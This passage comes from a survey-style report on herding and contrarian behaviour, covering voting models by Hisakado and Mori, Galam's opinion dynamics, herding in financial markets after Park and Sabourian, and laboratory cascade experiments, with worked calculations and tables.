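Both limits depend on how likely somebody is to break a long run. After *n* identical choices, people put the odds that the crowd is right at about *n*^(1/α′). These odds grow more slowly when people think less of others' signals, because each agreement then adds less. The next person dissents only if her own signal outweighs the odds. The chance of this is about *n*^(−α/α′) if the crowd is wrong and about *n*^(−(α + 1)/α′) if it is right, since such a signal would then be misleading and therefore rarer. A run can last forever only if the chances of dissent have a finite sum over all *n*, which requires an exponent below −1. Wrong runs are therefore sure to break if α′ is at least α, and right runs can last forever if α′ is less than α + 1.

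In the unbounded investment example, α is 1.

| Believed exponent α′ | Chance of a dissent after *n* choices, crowd wrong | Chance of a dissent after *n* choices, crowd right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | *n*^−1.25 | *n*^−2.5 | A wrong herd can last forever |
| 1 (correct) | *n*^−1 | *n*^−2 | Everyone is eventually right, after infinitely many expected mistakes |
| 1.5 | *n*^−0.67 | *n*^−1.33 | Efficient learning |
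| 2.5 | *n*^−0.4 | *n*^−0.8 | No herd lasts, right or wrong |

Mildly condescending people give earlier choices slightly too little weight, so their own choices reveal more of their signals. Each would choose better if she alone corrected her view of the others, but her mistake helps those who choose later, as the overconfidence of Bernardo and Welch's entrepreneurs does. Severely condescending people trust their own signals so much that someone always overturns the herd, even when it is correct.

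Even slight anti-condescension does harm, since any α′ below α allows wrong herds. The result resembles naive herding, but naive people forget that their predecessors copied, while anti-condescending people allow for the copying and overrate their predecessors' signals.

The boundary between mild and severe condescension depends only on extremely strong signals, so two groups with almost identical signals in everyday cases could fall on opposite sides of it. The theorem does not cover normally distributed signals, because their extremes are rarer than any power of *x* allows. The expected number of mistakes can also be finite but large. Arieli and colleagues leave open how that number changes with the degree of condescension, which a group of a few hundred people would need to know.

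## Populations that follow fixed majority and minority rules

The people in the previous section tried to infer the truth from earlier choices, even when they badly misjudged one another. Statistical physicists have built models of crowds in which most members just count how many others chose each option.

### Herders who copy the majority of three votes

*Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model* (Hisakado and Mori, 2011) describes a model in which people vote one after another for two candidates, one of whom is the right choice. Independents vote for the right candidate with probability *q*. The rest, a share *p* of voters, are herders, conformists who follow a fixed rule. They look at *r* earlier votes and copy the majority, or toss a coin if there is a tie.

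The easiest version to analyse is the one in which herders sample their *r* votes at random from the whole record. It is among those that Hisakado, Nakayama and Mori (2024), in *Information cascade on networks and phase transitions*, examine. Let *Z* be the share of votes so far for the right candidate, and let *r* be 3. The chance that at least two of the three sampled votes are right is

*m*(*Z*) = *Z*³ + 3*Z*²(1 − *Z*) = 3*Z*² − 2*Z*³

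If 60 per cent of the record is right, a herder is right 64.8 per cent of the time. The next vote is right with probability

*F*(*Z*) = (1 − *p*)*q* + *p* *m*(*Z*)

After *t* votes, one more vote changes the share *Z* by (*F*(*Z*) − *Z*)/(*t* + 1) on average. The share therefore drifts up when *F*(*Z*) is above *Z* and down when *F*(*Z*) is below *Z*, and the share can settle only where the two are equal.

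Suppose first that independents are guessing, so *q* = 1/2. An even split is then always a resting point, but it may not be a stable one. Close to an even split, sampling three votes magnifies a lead by half: if the record is one percentage point above 50 per cent, herders' votes are 1.5 points above it. Since only a share *p* of voters are herders, the next vote leans by 1.5*p* points. The lead fades if 1.5*p* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, so the threshold is two thirds. With more herders than that, the record settles at one of two shares:

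*Z* = 1/2 ± (1/2)√((3*p* − 2)/*p*)

With 80 per cent herders, one candidate ends up with 85 per cent of the votes, and which candidate depends on chance in the early voting. Hisakado and Mori call the change from one stable outcome to two the information cascade transition. The independents keep using their signals, so this is not a cascade in the sense used here.

When *q* is above 1/2, the independents pull the record towards the right candidate, and it takes more herders to sustain a wrong majority.

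| Accuracy of independents | Threshold share of herders if they sample three votes | Threshold if they see every vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 0 |
| 60% | 78.1% | 16.7% |
| 75% | 84.1% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 87.4% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 88.9% | 50% |

When the share of herders is below the threshold, they make the group more accurate. If independent voters are right 60 per cent of the time and 70 per cent of voters are herders, 82 per cent of votes end up right. If 90 per cent of voters are herders, which is above the threshold, the share of correct votes settles at either 95 or 7 per cent.

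The last column follows from Hisakado and Mori's exact solution for herders who copy the majority of the complete record. If all the herders vote wrongly, the right candidate gets (1 − *p*)*q* of the votes, which remains a minority when *p* is above 1 − 1/(2*q*). Showing herders more of the record therefore makes a wrong majority easier to sustain. Even if independents never err, a population with 80 per cent herders gets stuck on the wrong candidate one time in three.

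In *Information cascade on networks*, Hisakado and Mori (2015) found the same threshold whether herders sampled earlier voters evenly or favoured well-connected ones. The 2024 paper adds that, above the threshold, very well-connected voters lower the average share of correct votes.

### Why two votes are not enough

If herders copy a single vote drawn at random, they are right with probability *Z*. If they look at two, both votes are right with probability *Z*². The votes split with probability 2*Z*(1 − *Z*), and herders then toss a coin and are right half the time, so their overall probability of being right is again *Z*. In both cases, herders match the share of correct votes in the record without enlarging the majority's lead. The only resting point is *Z* = *q*, where herders are exactly as accurate as the independents, however many herders there are.

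A transition occurs only if herders exaggerate small leads, and sampling three votes is the simplest way for them to do so. In *Two kinds of Phase transitions in a Voting model* (Hisakado and Mori, 2012), herders see the whole record and respond along a smooth S-shaped curve. When independents are guessing, two outcomes are possible only if the curve is steep enough at an even split to magnify a lead.

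It also matters which three votes herders see. The 2011 paper concluded that a transition occurs when they see the latest three, but it relied on an approximation that treats those votes as independent draws. Hisakado and Mori (2014) corrected this in *Information cascade, Kirman's ant colony model, and kinetic Ising model*. However long the voting has gone on, a few independents in quick succession can overturn the majority among the latest three votes, so the group keeps switching between right and wrong majorities. With 90 per cent herders and independents who are right 60 per cent of the time, I calculate that a wrong majority among the latest three lasts for about 156 voters on average and a right one for about 338. In the long run, herders are right 68 per cent of the time.

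Longer windows make both right and wrong majorities last longer, but they prolong right ones more. Hisakado and Mori therefore let the window grow slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of votes. In their simulation, half the voters were herders and independents were right 60 per cent of the time. When herders saw all previous votes, the average share of right votes stalled at about 60 per cent. With the slowly growing window, it rose to 80 per cent, the maximum possible for this population.

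### Adding contrarians

Hisakado and Mori's 2011 model has no contrarians. As an illustration, suppose that a share *c* of voters sample three votes from the whole record, as the herders do, and vote against the majority they find. A contrarian is right with probability 1 − *m*(*Z*), so the next vote is right with probability

(1 − *p* − *c*)*q* + *p* *m*(*Z*) + *c*(1 − *m*(*Z*))

A herder and a contrarian who see the same sample always vote for opposite candidates, so each contrarian cancels one herder, and only the difference *p* − *c* now multiplies *m*(*Z*). When *q* = 1/2, two outcomes are possible if *p* − *c* is above 2/3. The 2024 paper has a similar result for voters who each follow their sample with some probability and otherwise go against it.

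When *q* is above 1/2, two independents would contribute evidence, but a herder and a contrarian cancel out and together contribute only as much as two people tossing coins. The next table assumes that independents are right 60 per cent of the time.

| Herders | Contrarians | Independents | Long-run share of right votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 10% | 95% or 7% |
| 80% | 0 | 20% | 90% or 22% |
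| 80% | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| 70% | 0 | 30% | 82% |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 54% |

Turning a tenth of the population in the first row from herders into contrarians rules out a wrong majority, whereas turning them into independents does not, because each switch to contrarian removes one herder and the new contrarian offsets another. But the contrarians are themselves wrong 85 per cent of the time, and the group is less accurate than the one in the fourth row, which has the same value of *p* − *c* and three times as many independents. With 20 per cent contrarians, the majority is still certain to be right eventually, but its margin is so small that the average voter does worse than an independent.

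### A quiz for 31 and 52 people

Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi (2011), in *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment*, looked for the transition among Japanese university students. Two groups of 31 answered 100 two-choice general-knowledge questions in 2010, and two groups of 52 answered 120 in 2011. Students answered in sequence, first on their own, then after seeing how many of the previous one, five or more people had chosen each answer, and finally after seeing the totals for everyone before them. A sample screen shows that 22 of the 31 people so far had wrongly picked Beethoven over Tchaikovsky as the composer of the "Pathétique" symphony.

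The researchers varied the amount of herding by using questions of different difficulty. They assumed that students who knew an answer always gave it, and that the others guessed when alone and were wrong half the time. They therefore estimated the share who did not know as twice the share of wrong answers given alone. They counted these students as herders, although the students may have copied others because they inferred that others knew the answer, and not because they followed a fixed rule. The researchers excluded questions that fewer than about 45 per cent had answered correctly alone, since the wording had probably misled people.

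| Group size | Estimated share of herders | Wrong majority after everyone had answered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 98% | 26 of 52 |
| 31 | 75% | 5 of 54 |
| 31 | 49% | 1 of 33 |
| 31 | 26% | 0 of 25 |
| 52 | 97% | 16 of 43 |
| 52 | 79% | 9 of 46 |
| 52 | 63% | 2 of 45 |
| 52 | 42% | 0 of 33 |
| 52 | 21% | 0 of 11 |

Wrong majorities gradually became more common as herding increased, with no visible jump. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that groups this small cannot prove that a transition exists. They also found that, as more people answered, the share of right answers settled quickly when most students knew the answer and hardly at all when nearly everyone was a herder.

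They then fitted a model to the 2011 data to estimate how students who did not know an answer responded to the totals. In the model, such a student follows a unanimous record about 86 per cent of the time. In simulations of up to a million voters who behaved this way, wrong majorities could last only if herders made up more than 93.4 per cent of the population. On that estimate, the nine wrong majorities at 79 per cent herders would eventually have become correct.

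I would put little weight on the exact figure. With 52 people, the estimated share of herders for a single question can easily be off by 13 percentage points, so the questions in the 97 per cent row probably fall on both sides of the threshold. It is also hard to tell slow correction from no correction. In the three-vote model with guessing independents and 60 per cent herders, which is below the threshold, the 2024 paper's formula implies that the number of votes must grow about a thousandfold to halve the typical distance from an even split. A later experiment, *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment* (2015), asked people to guess which of two urns they faced and measured how strongly later guesses depended on the first. It also had to extrapolate to larger groups, and it found only that a transition was possible.

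### When everyone revises at once

Voters in a sequence choose once and their votes stay in the record, whereas people discussing politics can change their minds repeatedly. Galam, in *Contrarian Deterministic Effect*, published in 2004, divides a large population at random into groups of three. Everyone adopts the majority opinion of their group, and then a share *c*, the contrarians, switch to the opposite one. The population is reshuffled into new groups and the process repeats. If *Z* is now the share of people who hold opinion A, the share after the next round is

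(1 − 2*c*)*m*(*Z*) + *c*

Near an even split, each round multiplies the gap from 50 per cent by 1.5(1 − 2*c*). That number determines what happens.

| Share of contrarians | What happens to an initial majority |
|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | It lasts (at 85 to 15 if 10% are contrarians) |
| 1/6 to 1/2 | It shrinks to an even split |
| 1/2 to 5/6 | It changes sides every round, by less each time |
| Above 5/6 | It changes sides every round forever (between 85 and 15 if 90% are contrarians) |

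The threshold of one sixth reflects the cancellation described earlier. Without independents, *p* − *c* equals 1 − 2*c*, which is above 2/3 exactly when *c* is below 1/6. Larger discussion groups increase a majority's lead more, so it takes more contrarians to remove the majority. Galam's formula gives a threshold of 23 per cent for groups of five (the paper prints 33) and 30 per cent for groups of nine.

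Galam presented the near-ties in the American election of 2000 and the German election of 2002 as inevitable results of contrarian behaviour, and predicted that such elections would become common. Two close elections are slim evidence for this explanation, since the model was not tested against any other.

*Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics* (Galam, 2025) identified the alternation much later. *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (Galam, 2026) then gave people one probability of opposing a unanimous group and another of opposing a two-to-one majority. The thresholds depend only on the sum of the two probabilities. A majority lasts if the sum is below 1/3, and lasting alternation requires a sum above 5/3. People can therefore eliminate majorities without ever opposing a two-to-one majority, if they oppose unanimous groups more than a third of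 the time.

Real contrarians may give in when nearly everybody disagrees with them. Bagnoli and Rechtman (2015), in *Bifurcations in models of a society of reasonable contrarians and conformists*, study people who tend to oppose ordinary majorities but usually join overwhelming ones, so they fit this report's definition of contrarians only part of the time. In the main case, each person looks at 20 random people, and then everyone revises their opinion at the same time. A majority of more than 90 per cent counts as overwhelming.

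| Share of conformists | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| Above 67.6% | A lasting majority |
| 32.5% to 67.6% | An even split |
| 6.7% to 32.5% | Regular alternation between two shares |
| Below 6.7% | Mostly chaos |

Chaos here means that opinion swings irregularly although the equation contains no randomness, and that a tiny difference in the starting share soon produces a completely different history. It arises because a moderate majority for A pushes opinion towards B, but an overwhelming one keeps most people at A, so the size of each swing is sensitive to the size of the one before. The swings also require contact between distant parts of the population. When Bagnoli and Rechtman placed reasonable contrarians on a ring where they could see only their neighbours, average opinion hovered around 50 per cent. Replacing enough of the local links with random ones brought the swings back.

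### Contrarians and random noise

Galam (2026) argues in *Contrarian Majority Dynamics* that contrarians differ from random noise, such as the jostling of atoms in a warm magnet, although physicists often treat dissent as noise. In a magnet at a steady temperature, any change between two patterns happens as often as its reverse, but this is not true of Galam's groups of three. With 20 per cent contrarians, one cycle through three patterns of opinion is 16 times as likely to run in one direction as in the other, even when the overall split stays at 50–50.

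The calculation is correct, but it does not distinguish contrarians from people who sometimes choose at random. Somebody who opposes the majority 20 per cent of the time behaves exactly like somebody who follows it 60 per cent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. Groups of such coin-tossers would go through the same cycle with the same 16-to-1 imbalance, so the imbalance comes from people revising together by majority rule, whatever their motive for departing from it. To identify contrarians, an observer would have to track individuals and see whether the same people kept opposing their groups.

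### Why a growing record damps the swings

Suppose that everybody is a contrarian and 60 per cent favour A. In Galam's model, A's share drops to 35 per cent in the next round, because everyone updates their opinion at once. If people instead vote one at a time after seeing the record of earlier votes, the share changes much more slowly. After 1,000 votes, the next voter picks B with probability 0.65, but this vote changes A's share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the following voter sees almost the same record.

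With a record of *t* votes, a small gap from an even split changes by an average factor of 1 − 2.5/(*t* + 1), compared with −1.5 in each of Galam's rounds. Apart from chance fluctuations, the gap shrinks steadily without changing sign. The upper threshold of five sixths disappears, while the lower threshold of one sixth remains. Similarly, the contrarian tastes discussed earlier produced endless alternation when people cared only about the latest choice.

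Damping can occur without a permanent record, as long as few people revise at a time. The July paper shows that Galam's equation also gives the chance that one randomly selected person ends up with opinion A. But if people in a large population revised one by one, each revision would barely change the total, and the lasting alternation would disappear. The paper does not cover this case because it considers only contrarian shares of up to one half.

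### What a head count can reveal about the truth

Galam's model and Bagnoli and Rechtman's have no right answer, so they describe agreement rather than learning. One could add a right answer by treating people's first opinions as private signals. If these signals are right two times in three, a first poll of a large population shows which answer is right. If fewer than one person in six is a contrarian, the majority for that answer lasts. If one in five is, the majority falls from 67 to 55 per cent after ten rounds and keeps shrinking. Nobody receives new evidence, so later opinions cannot restore it, though a record of the first poll would still show the right answer.

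In Hisakado and Mori's model, independents keep adding evidence, but herders use it only by counting votes. This makes a wrong majority much harder to reverse than a cascade among people who reason. Publishing a signal has no effect, because herders would ignore it. Suppose 90 per cent of voters are herders who sample three votes, and independents are right 60 per cent of the time. If the first 1,000 votes have settled into a stable majority for the wrong candidate, it would take about 750 right votes in a row before the vote share began to drift towards the right one. After 2,000 votes, it would take twice as many.

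In this population, the leading candidate eventually gets 95.5 per cent of the votes if he is the right choice and 92.6 per cent if he is not, because independents vote against the majority more often when it is wrong. After a few thousand votes, an onlooker who knew the shares of herders and independents could usually tell from the record whether the majority was right, even if nine voters in ten kept copying a wrong majority.

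## Following and opposing the crowd in financial markets

In most of the models so far, an option costs the last person no more than the first, but a share's price rises as people buy it. By the time a newcomer learns from earlier purchases that a share is promising, the price already reflects that news.

Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and each private signal is right two times in three. A dealer sees every trade and sets the price at the share's expected value given the trades so far. After two purchases that reveal good signals, the odds are 4 to 1 and the price is 0.80. In the standard model, the third person would copy the others whatever her signal. Here, a good signal raises her valuation to 0.89, so she buys, and a bad signal lowers it to 0.67, so she sells. Her trade reveals her signal, so no cascade starts.

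The same happens at any price, because the trader and the dealer draw the same conclusions from the record, and her signal is the only thing she knows that the dealer doesn't. *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) showed that price adjustments prevent herding when traders have private information only about how a shock affects the asset's value. The price resembles the congestion costs discussed earlier, but it rises by exactly as much as purchases raise the share's expected value.

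This protection depends on trading being nearly free. At odds of 1,000 to 1, a trader in the example gains less than 0.001 by acting on her signal, so a fee of that size would keep her out of the market. *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets* (Park and Sabourian, 2011) describes a model by Lee in which such costs hold traders back until they all enter at once and the price jumps. It also describes a model by Cipriani and Guarino in which traders have private reasons to buy or sell in addition to their information. As the traders' estimates converge on the market's, those reasons eventually outweigh their information, and learning stops.

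### Knowing that there is news

Avery and Zemsky found that herding returns if traders also know whether a shock has happened and the dealer does not. For example, a share might be worth 100 with no news, 125 with good news and 75 with bad news. Informed traders know whether there is news, and if there is, each has a signal about whether it is good or bad that is right two times in three. A trader with a bad signal initially values the share at about 92 and sells.

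Suppose that after a long quiet spell and then several purchases, the dealer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of no news, 7.5 per cent of good news and 2.5 per cent of bad news. The price is then 101.25. The trader with the bad signal knows there is news, so the purchases lead her to think good news is three times as likely as bad. Her own signal halves those odds to 1.5 to 1, so she values the share at 105 and buys.

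Herd buying of this kind cannot raise the price far. Informed traders are buying whether their signals are good or bad, so each further purchase is evidence that there is news, but not that the news is good. Avery and Zemsky added uncertainty about the quality of traders' information so that large price movements could occur. Park and Sabourian, citing later work by Chamley, say that large movements during herding are extremely unlikely even with this added uncertainty.

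### Reversing an initial choice

Park and Sabourian argue that herding needs only three possible values for the asset and the right kind of signal. In their model, traders arrive one at a time, and each may buy one share, sell one or do nothing. The dealer quotes an ask price for buyers and a lower bid price for sellers. Some traders are noise traders, who trade at random for reasons outside the model. The rest are informed and want only to make money.

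An informed trader *buy-herds* if three things are true:

- On her signal alone, she would have sold at the opening bid price.
- After seeing the trades so far, she values the share above the current ask price.
- The market's estimate of the share's value has risen since the start.

She makes a *buy-contrarian* trade if the first two conditions hold but the market's estimate has fallen. The definitions for selling are symmetric. Both kinds of trader reverse their initial choice because of what they infer from others' trades. Neither has a preference for agreeing or disagreeing with others, so they are not conformists or contrarians in the sense used here. "Herding" in this model also describes one trader's behavior, not a run in which everyone acts alike. Some informed traders always act on their signals, and the price eventually converges to the true value.

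A signal's effect depends on how likely it is at each possible value of the share. A *U-shaped* signal is more likely when the value is very high or very low than when it is in the middle, while a *hill-shaped* signal is most likely when the value is in the middle. Park and Sabourian give the example of a company that may appoint an uncompromising reformer, who would either transform it or wreck it. A tip that the appointment is likely is U-shaped, and a tip that it is unlikely is hill-shaped.

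"Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets" proves that only traders with U-shaped signals can herd and only traders with hill-shaped signals can make contrarian trades. If such a signal exists and leans towards one extreme, and there are enough noise traders, some trader will reverse her choice with positive probability. Noise traders matter because the dealer profits from them and can therefore keep the gap between the bid and ask prices small.

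This also explains Avery and Zemsky's result, since both of their signals about the direction of news are U-shaped. Extra kinds of uncertainty are not enough to cause herding. Informed traders who knew only whether the share had its lowest value would never herd, even though they would still know something that the dealer did not.

### A three-value example

In this illustrative calculation, a share is equally likely to be worth 75, 100 or 125. A quarter of traders are informed. The others buy, sell or do nothing with equal probability. The table shows the signals in two separate markets.

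| Market | Signal | Probability if worth 75 | If worth 100 | If worth 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bad news | 45% | 40% | 10% |
| First | U-shaped | 50% | 15% | 30% |
| First | Good news | 5% | 45% | 60% |
| Second | Bad news | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Second | Hill-shaped | 35% | 55% | 15% |
| Second | Good news | 5% | 10% | 80% |

The mechanism is easiest to see when an announcement rules out one value. If everyone learned that the share was not worth 75, the price would rise to 112.50. The U-shaped signal is twice as likely at 125 as at 100, so a trader with that signal would value the share at 116.67 and buy. If everyone learned that the share was not worth 125, the price would fall to 87.50. The hill-shaped signal is more likely at 100 than at 75, so a trader with that signal would value the share at 90.28 and buy.

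A run of trades can have the same effect by making one extreme very unlikely. The next table tracks the trader with the U-shaped signal in the first market and the trader with the hill-shaped signal in the second.

| Signal | Trades so far | Market's estimate | Bid | Ask | Trader's estimate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | None | 100 | 97.19 | 103.35 | 94.74 | Sells |
| U-shaped | Six purchases | 114.08 | 112.36 | 115.26 | 115.37 | Buys (herding) |
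| Hill-shaped | None | 100 | 96.29 | 104.75 | 95.24 | Sells |
| Hill-shaped | Seven sales | 83.03 | 81.79 | 84.29 | 84.45 | Buys (contrarian) |

Both traders sell at first because their signals lean towards 75. After six purchases in the first market, the public probability of 75 is only 5 per cent, so the share is probably worth 100 or 125, and the U-shaped signal favours 125. After seven sales in the second market, the public probability of 125 is under 4 per cent, so the share is probably worth 75 or 100, and the hill-shaped signal favours 100.

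### Why herding lasts and contrarian trading does not

When either trader switches to buying, purchases become more common. In the first market, each purchase makes a value of 75 even less likely, which strengthens the reason to herd. In the second, each purchase makes 125 more likely again, and because the hill-shaped signal is evidence against 125, the trader's estimate falls behind the market's.

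In the example, one sale stops herd buying that has just begun, but five sales are needed after five more purchases. Contrarian buying stops after one purchase if it has just begun, and after eight if five more sales have come first. Contrarian buying therefore becomes harder to stop as others keep selling, but the contrarian traders' own purchases bring it closer to ending.

Park and Sabourian prove this pattern for markets in which a higher true value always makes purchases more likely and sales less likely. Herding can then continue while the price climbs almost to the highest possible value, even if the share's true value is the lowest possible. In Avery and Zemsky's simpler example, herding is fragile because purchases during herding are no more likely after good news than after bad.

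Both kinds of reversal also make prices more volatile than in Park and Sabourian's benchmark, an "opaque" market in which informed traders stick to their opening choices. For example, when 100 and 125 are the most likely values, the U-shaped signal favours 125, so if the trader with that signal buys instead of continuing to sell, purchases become stronger evidence for 125 and sales stronger evidence against it. A reversal by the trader with the hill-shaped signal has the same effect when the most likely values are 75 and 100.

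More informative trades move the price more, so the dealer sets the bid and ask prices further apart to avoid losing money to informed traders. Economists call a market with a wider gap less liquid. For the same initial public beliefs, herding widens the gap in the example from 2.36 to 2.90, and contrarian trading widens it from 1.90 to 2.50.

Whether contrarian trading raises volatility depends on the benchmark. Park and Sabourian also use a benchmark in which traders compare their initial estimate with the current price but learn nothing from earlier trades. Herding still raises volatility relative to this benchmark, but they cannot conclude the same about contrarian trading. In the example, the trader with the hill-shaped signal initially values the share at 95.24, so she would buy at 84.29 even if she learned nothing from the seven sales. Her contrarian buying therefore adds no volatility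 relative to this benchmark.

### What people do in experimental markets

In separate experiments published in 2005, Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider and Cipriani and Guarino tested markets in which a share had two possible values and theory predicts no herding. Park and Sgroi report in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets* (2016) that herding rarely made up more than 10 to 20 per cent of trades in those experiments, and usually much less. In Cipriani and Guarino's experiment, 73 per cent of decisions fitted the theory. Participants in both experiments tended to trade against the crowd when they should have followed their own signals.

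Park and Sgroi tested the three-value theory with 230 participants from universities in Toronto, Cambridge and Warwick. Each person could trade once in each of six rounds, in a random order, and the researchers recorded 1,347 decisions. The share was worth 75, 100 or 125. A computer added random noise trades and set a single price, assuming that participants followed the theory. Each participant received good news, bad news or a third signal, which was hill-shaped in two rounds, U-shaped in two, and ordinary good or bad news in the other two.

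Participants could also pass, which is never optimal under the theory. But they already owned one share, so passing meant keeping it. Park and Sgroi therefore analysed the data twice, once counting passes as errors and once as weak purchases.

| | Passes count as errors | Passes count as weak purchases |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions that fit the theory | 69.5% | 74.6% |
| Herding trades made when the theory called for them | 18% | 31% |
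| Contrarian trades made when the theory called for them | 62% | 77% |

People herded much less than the theory predicts. Contrarian trading came closer to the prediction, but prices seldom fell, so people had few chances to make the contrarian trades it predicts. When passes are counted as errors, a hill-shaped signal raised the probability of a contrarian trade by about 34 percentage points compared with other signals, while a U-shaped signal raised the probability of herding by only about 6 points. Among people who never passed, the increase in herding was 10 points.

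Other evidence on the U-shaped signal is weaker still. Herding made up 14 per cent of trades when a U-shaped signal leaned towards bad news, compared with 19 and 13 per cent in the two rounds with hill-shaped signals, where nobody should have herded. Inexperience with markets may not explain the low rate of correct herding. Park and Sgroi say that financial professionals herded at a similar rate in a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, which used Avery and Zemsky's version with uncertain news.

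### Selling on good news

People with good news were more contrarian than the theory predicts. They should have bought at any price, but each 1 per cent rise in the price above its starting level lowered their probability of buying by about half a percentage point. Participants in the 2005 experiments also sold on good news when prices were high. Prices fell too rarely in Park and Sgroi's experiment to show clearly whether people with bad news bought when prices were low.

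Park and Sgroi tested several explanations by counting how many decisions each one fitted. The standard theory fitted 69.5 per cent of decisions when passes counted as errors.

| Explanation | Decisions that fit |
|---|---|
| People dislike risk | 48% to 65% in most versions |
| People mind losses more than they value gains | Under 38% |
| People err only when the decision is close | 67% of the remaining decisions |
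| People ignore earlier trades and keep to their initial choice | 73.6% |
| People think that most others trade at random | 71.6% |

Risk aversion could explain selling at a high price, because the sale brings a certain gain, but it predicts too little buying elsewhere. The fourth explanation fits the data best, but it cannot explain why anyone's choice would change with the price.

Park and Sgroi also considered people who give too much weight to their own signal and too little to the record. Such people would see a rising price as partly unjustified, so they would sell too early and herd too late. This bias explains some of the extra contrarian trades but little of the herding. It also predicts no herding in the rounds with hill-shaped signals, but herding occurred in those rounds. None of these tests shows whether some participants simply liked to bet against the crowd.

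This selling affects prices, whatever its cause. In a trading experiment based on the same theory, *When herding and contrarianism foster market efficiency* found that prices strayed from their efficient level in particular because of contrarian trades that the theory does not justify.

Real traders can also choose when to act. *Herding, Contrarianism and Delay in Financial Market Trading* (Park and Sgroi, 2012) reports an experiment with about 2,000 trades in which participants had this choice. Herding and contrarian trading were both more pronounced than in comparable experiments with a fixed trading order. People with clear good or bad news tended to trade first, then those with hill-shaped signals, and finally those with U-shaped signals. Many trades came in bursts, but Park and Sgroi found no evidence that herding or private information caused the bursts.

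## What experiments show about who follows, ignores or opposes

In trading experiments, a share's price moves with its popularity, so someone who bets against the crowd may simply think the share has become too expensive. Guessing games without prices rule out that explanation. Most of them follow the design Anderson and Holt introduced in 1997, which closely matches the two-in-three example.

The experimenter secretly picks one of two urns. *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* (Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber, 2016) describes a version in which one urn holds two white balls and one black, and the other holds two black and one white. Participants take turns to draw a ball, look at it privately, put it back and tell the whole group which urn they think it came from. As before, two matching guesses should start a cascade.

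Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses made one possible, but people also broke them. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck report in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information* that when people's own signal contradicts a cascade in such experiments, they typically join it 65 to 75 per cent of the time and follow their signal the rest of the time.

Payments can change these rates. Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues (2019) report in *Information choice in a social learning experiment* that cascades formed significantly less often when Hung and Plott (2001) paid everyone in a group according to whether the majority guessed correctly. Under that rule, an early guesser has a reason to reveal her ball, because later guessers can use the information. When Hung and Plott instead rewarded people for agreeing with the majority, cascades became more common.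 Both results show that people respond to rewards, but not what the same people would do without rewards.

### How much dissent comes from mistakes

A person who breaks a cascade may trust her own signal too much, enjoy being different or have made a mistake. The first person in each round has no crowd to follow or oppose, so if she goes against her own signal, she has made a mistake. In a dataset of 14 experiments that Duffy and colleagues used, first guessers went against their own signal 10.1 per cent of the time.

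If mistakes were equally common in every situation, they would explain less than half of the broken cascades. But people may make more mistakes when less is at stake. Goeree, Palfrey, Rogers and McKelvey (2007) included this in a model called quantal response equilibrium. In this model, people choose the better option more often when its advantage is larger, and they allow for other people's mistakes.

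The next table shows an illustrative calculation from a standard version of this model. Signals are right two times in three, and the error rate is set so that first guessers go against their own signal 10 per cent of the time.

| Matching guesses so far | Chance that a person with a contrary signal dissents |
|---|---|
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 21% |
| 5 | 18% |

These rates average 26 per cent, within the range experimenters usually observe, even though nobody in the calculation likes to differ or overrates her own signal. Mistakes by earlier people make their guesses less informative. Two matching guesses give public odds of only 2.3 to 1, instead of 4 to 1 without mistakes, so a third person who draws a contrary ball is nearly undecided. Each further matching guess then raises the odds, as it does when a crowd includes independents.

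March and Ziegelmeyer (2009), in *Behavioral Social Learning*, report that laboratory cascades start later than the standard model predicts and that people with weak contrary signals often break short ones. Observers grow more confident as a cascade lengthens, and long cascades survive even strong contrary signals, whereas cascades in the standard model stay fragile.

Goeree and colleagues had groups of 20 and 40 people guess in sequence, and these sequences were long enough for cascades to form, collapse and form again. When a cascade on one urn replaced a cascade on the other, the change was more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The model explains this too, because contrary signals are twice as common when the run is wrong. In the calculation above, the next person breaks a wrong run of two 26 per cent of the time and a right one 14 per cent of the time.

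### When people should contradict their own signal

Even with mistakes of this kind, a person with correct beliefs who errs less when more is at stake will choose the better option more than half the time. Weizsäcker (2010) combined 13 experiments and used participants' choices to estimate when they would have done better to contradict their own signals. In those situations, most people still followed their own signals. The average participant contradicted their signal only when the odds that it was wrong passed 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough. If signals are right two times in three, this amounts to counting one's own signal twice.

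Goeree and colleagues also found that mistakes alone did not fully explain people's guesses. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2015) note in the working paper *Lone Wolf or Herd Animal?* that Goeree and colleagues' model fitted better when it included base-rate neglect, a tendency to give too little weight to what one knew before the latest signal. Here, that earlier knowledge is the record of previous guesses.

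Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2013) later revised Weizsäcker's method and added another experiment, which brought the dataset to 31,086 decisions by more than 3,000 people. They confirmed that people give too much weight to their own signals, but found a smaller bias than Weizsäcker had.

People may show this bias without disliking crowds. They may underrate other people's evidence, or not realise how much information several guesses contain together. *Majority rules* (Mercier and Morin, 2019), a review of the experimental literature, describes a study in which participants consistently underestimated how likely a majority was to be right. The 2015 working paper suggests that participants may also feel obliged to use a signal because the experimenter gave it to them.

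The usual design may also exaggerate the bias. After the first few guesses, following others is nearly always the better choice, so most mistakes look like too much trust in one's own signal. Duffy and colleagues ran a 2019 experiment that allowed mistakes in either direction. They put 128 participants, mostly Edinburgh students, into sequences of four. From the second position on, each person had to choose between drawing a ball and seeing the earlier guesses.

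| Position | Better source if everyone else chooses well | Share who chose to see others' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Second | A ball | 17% |
| Third | A ball | 59% |
| Fourth | Others' guesses | 84% |

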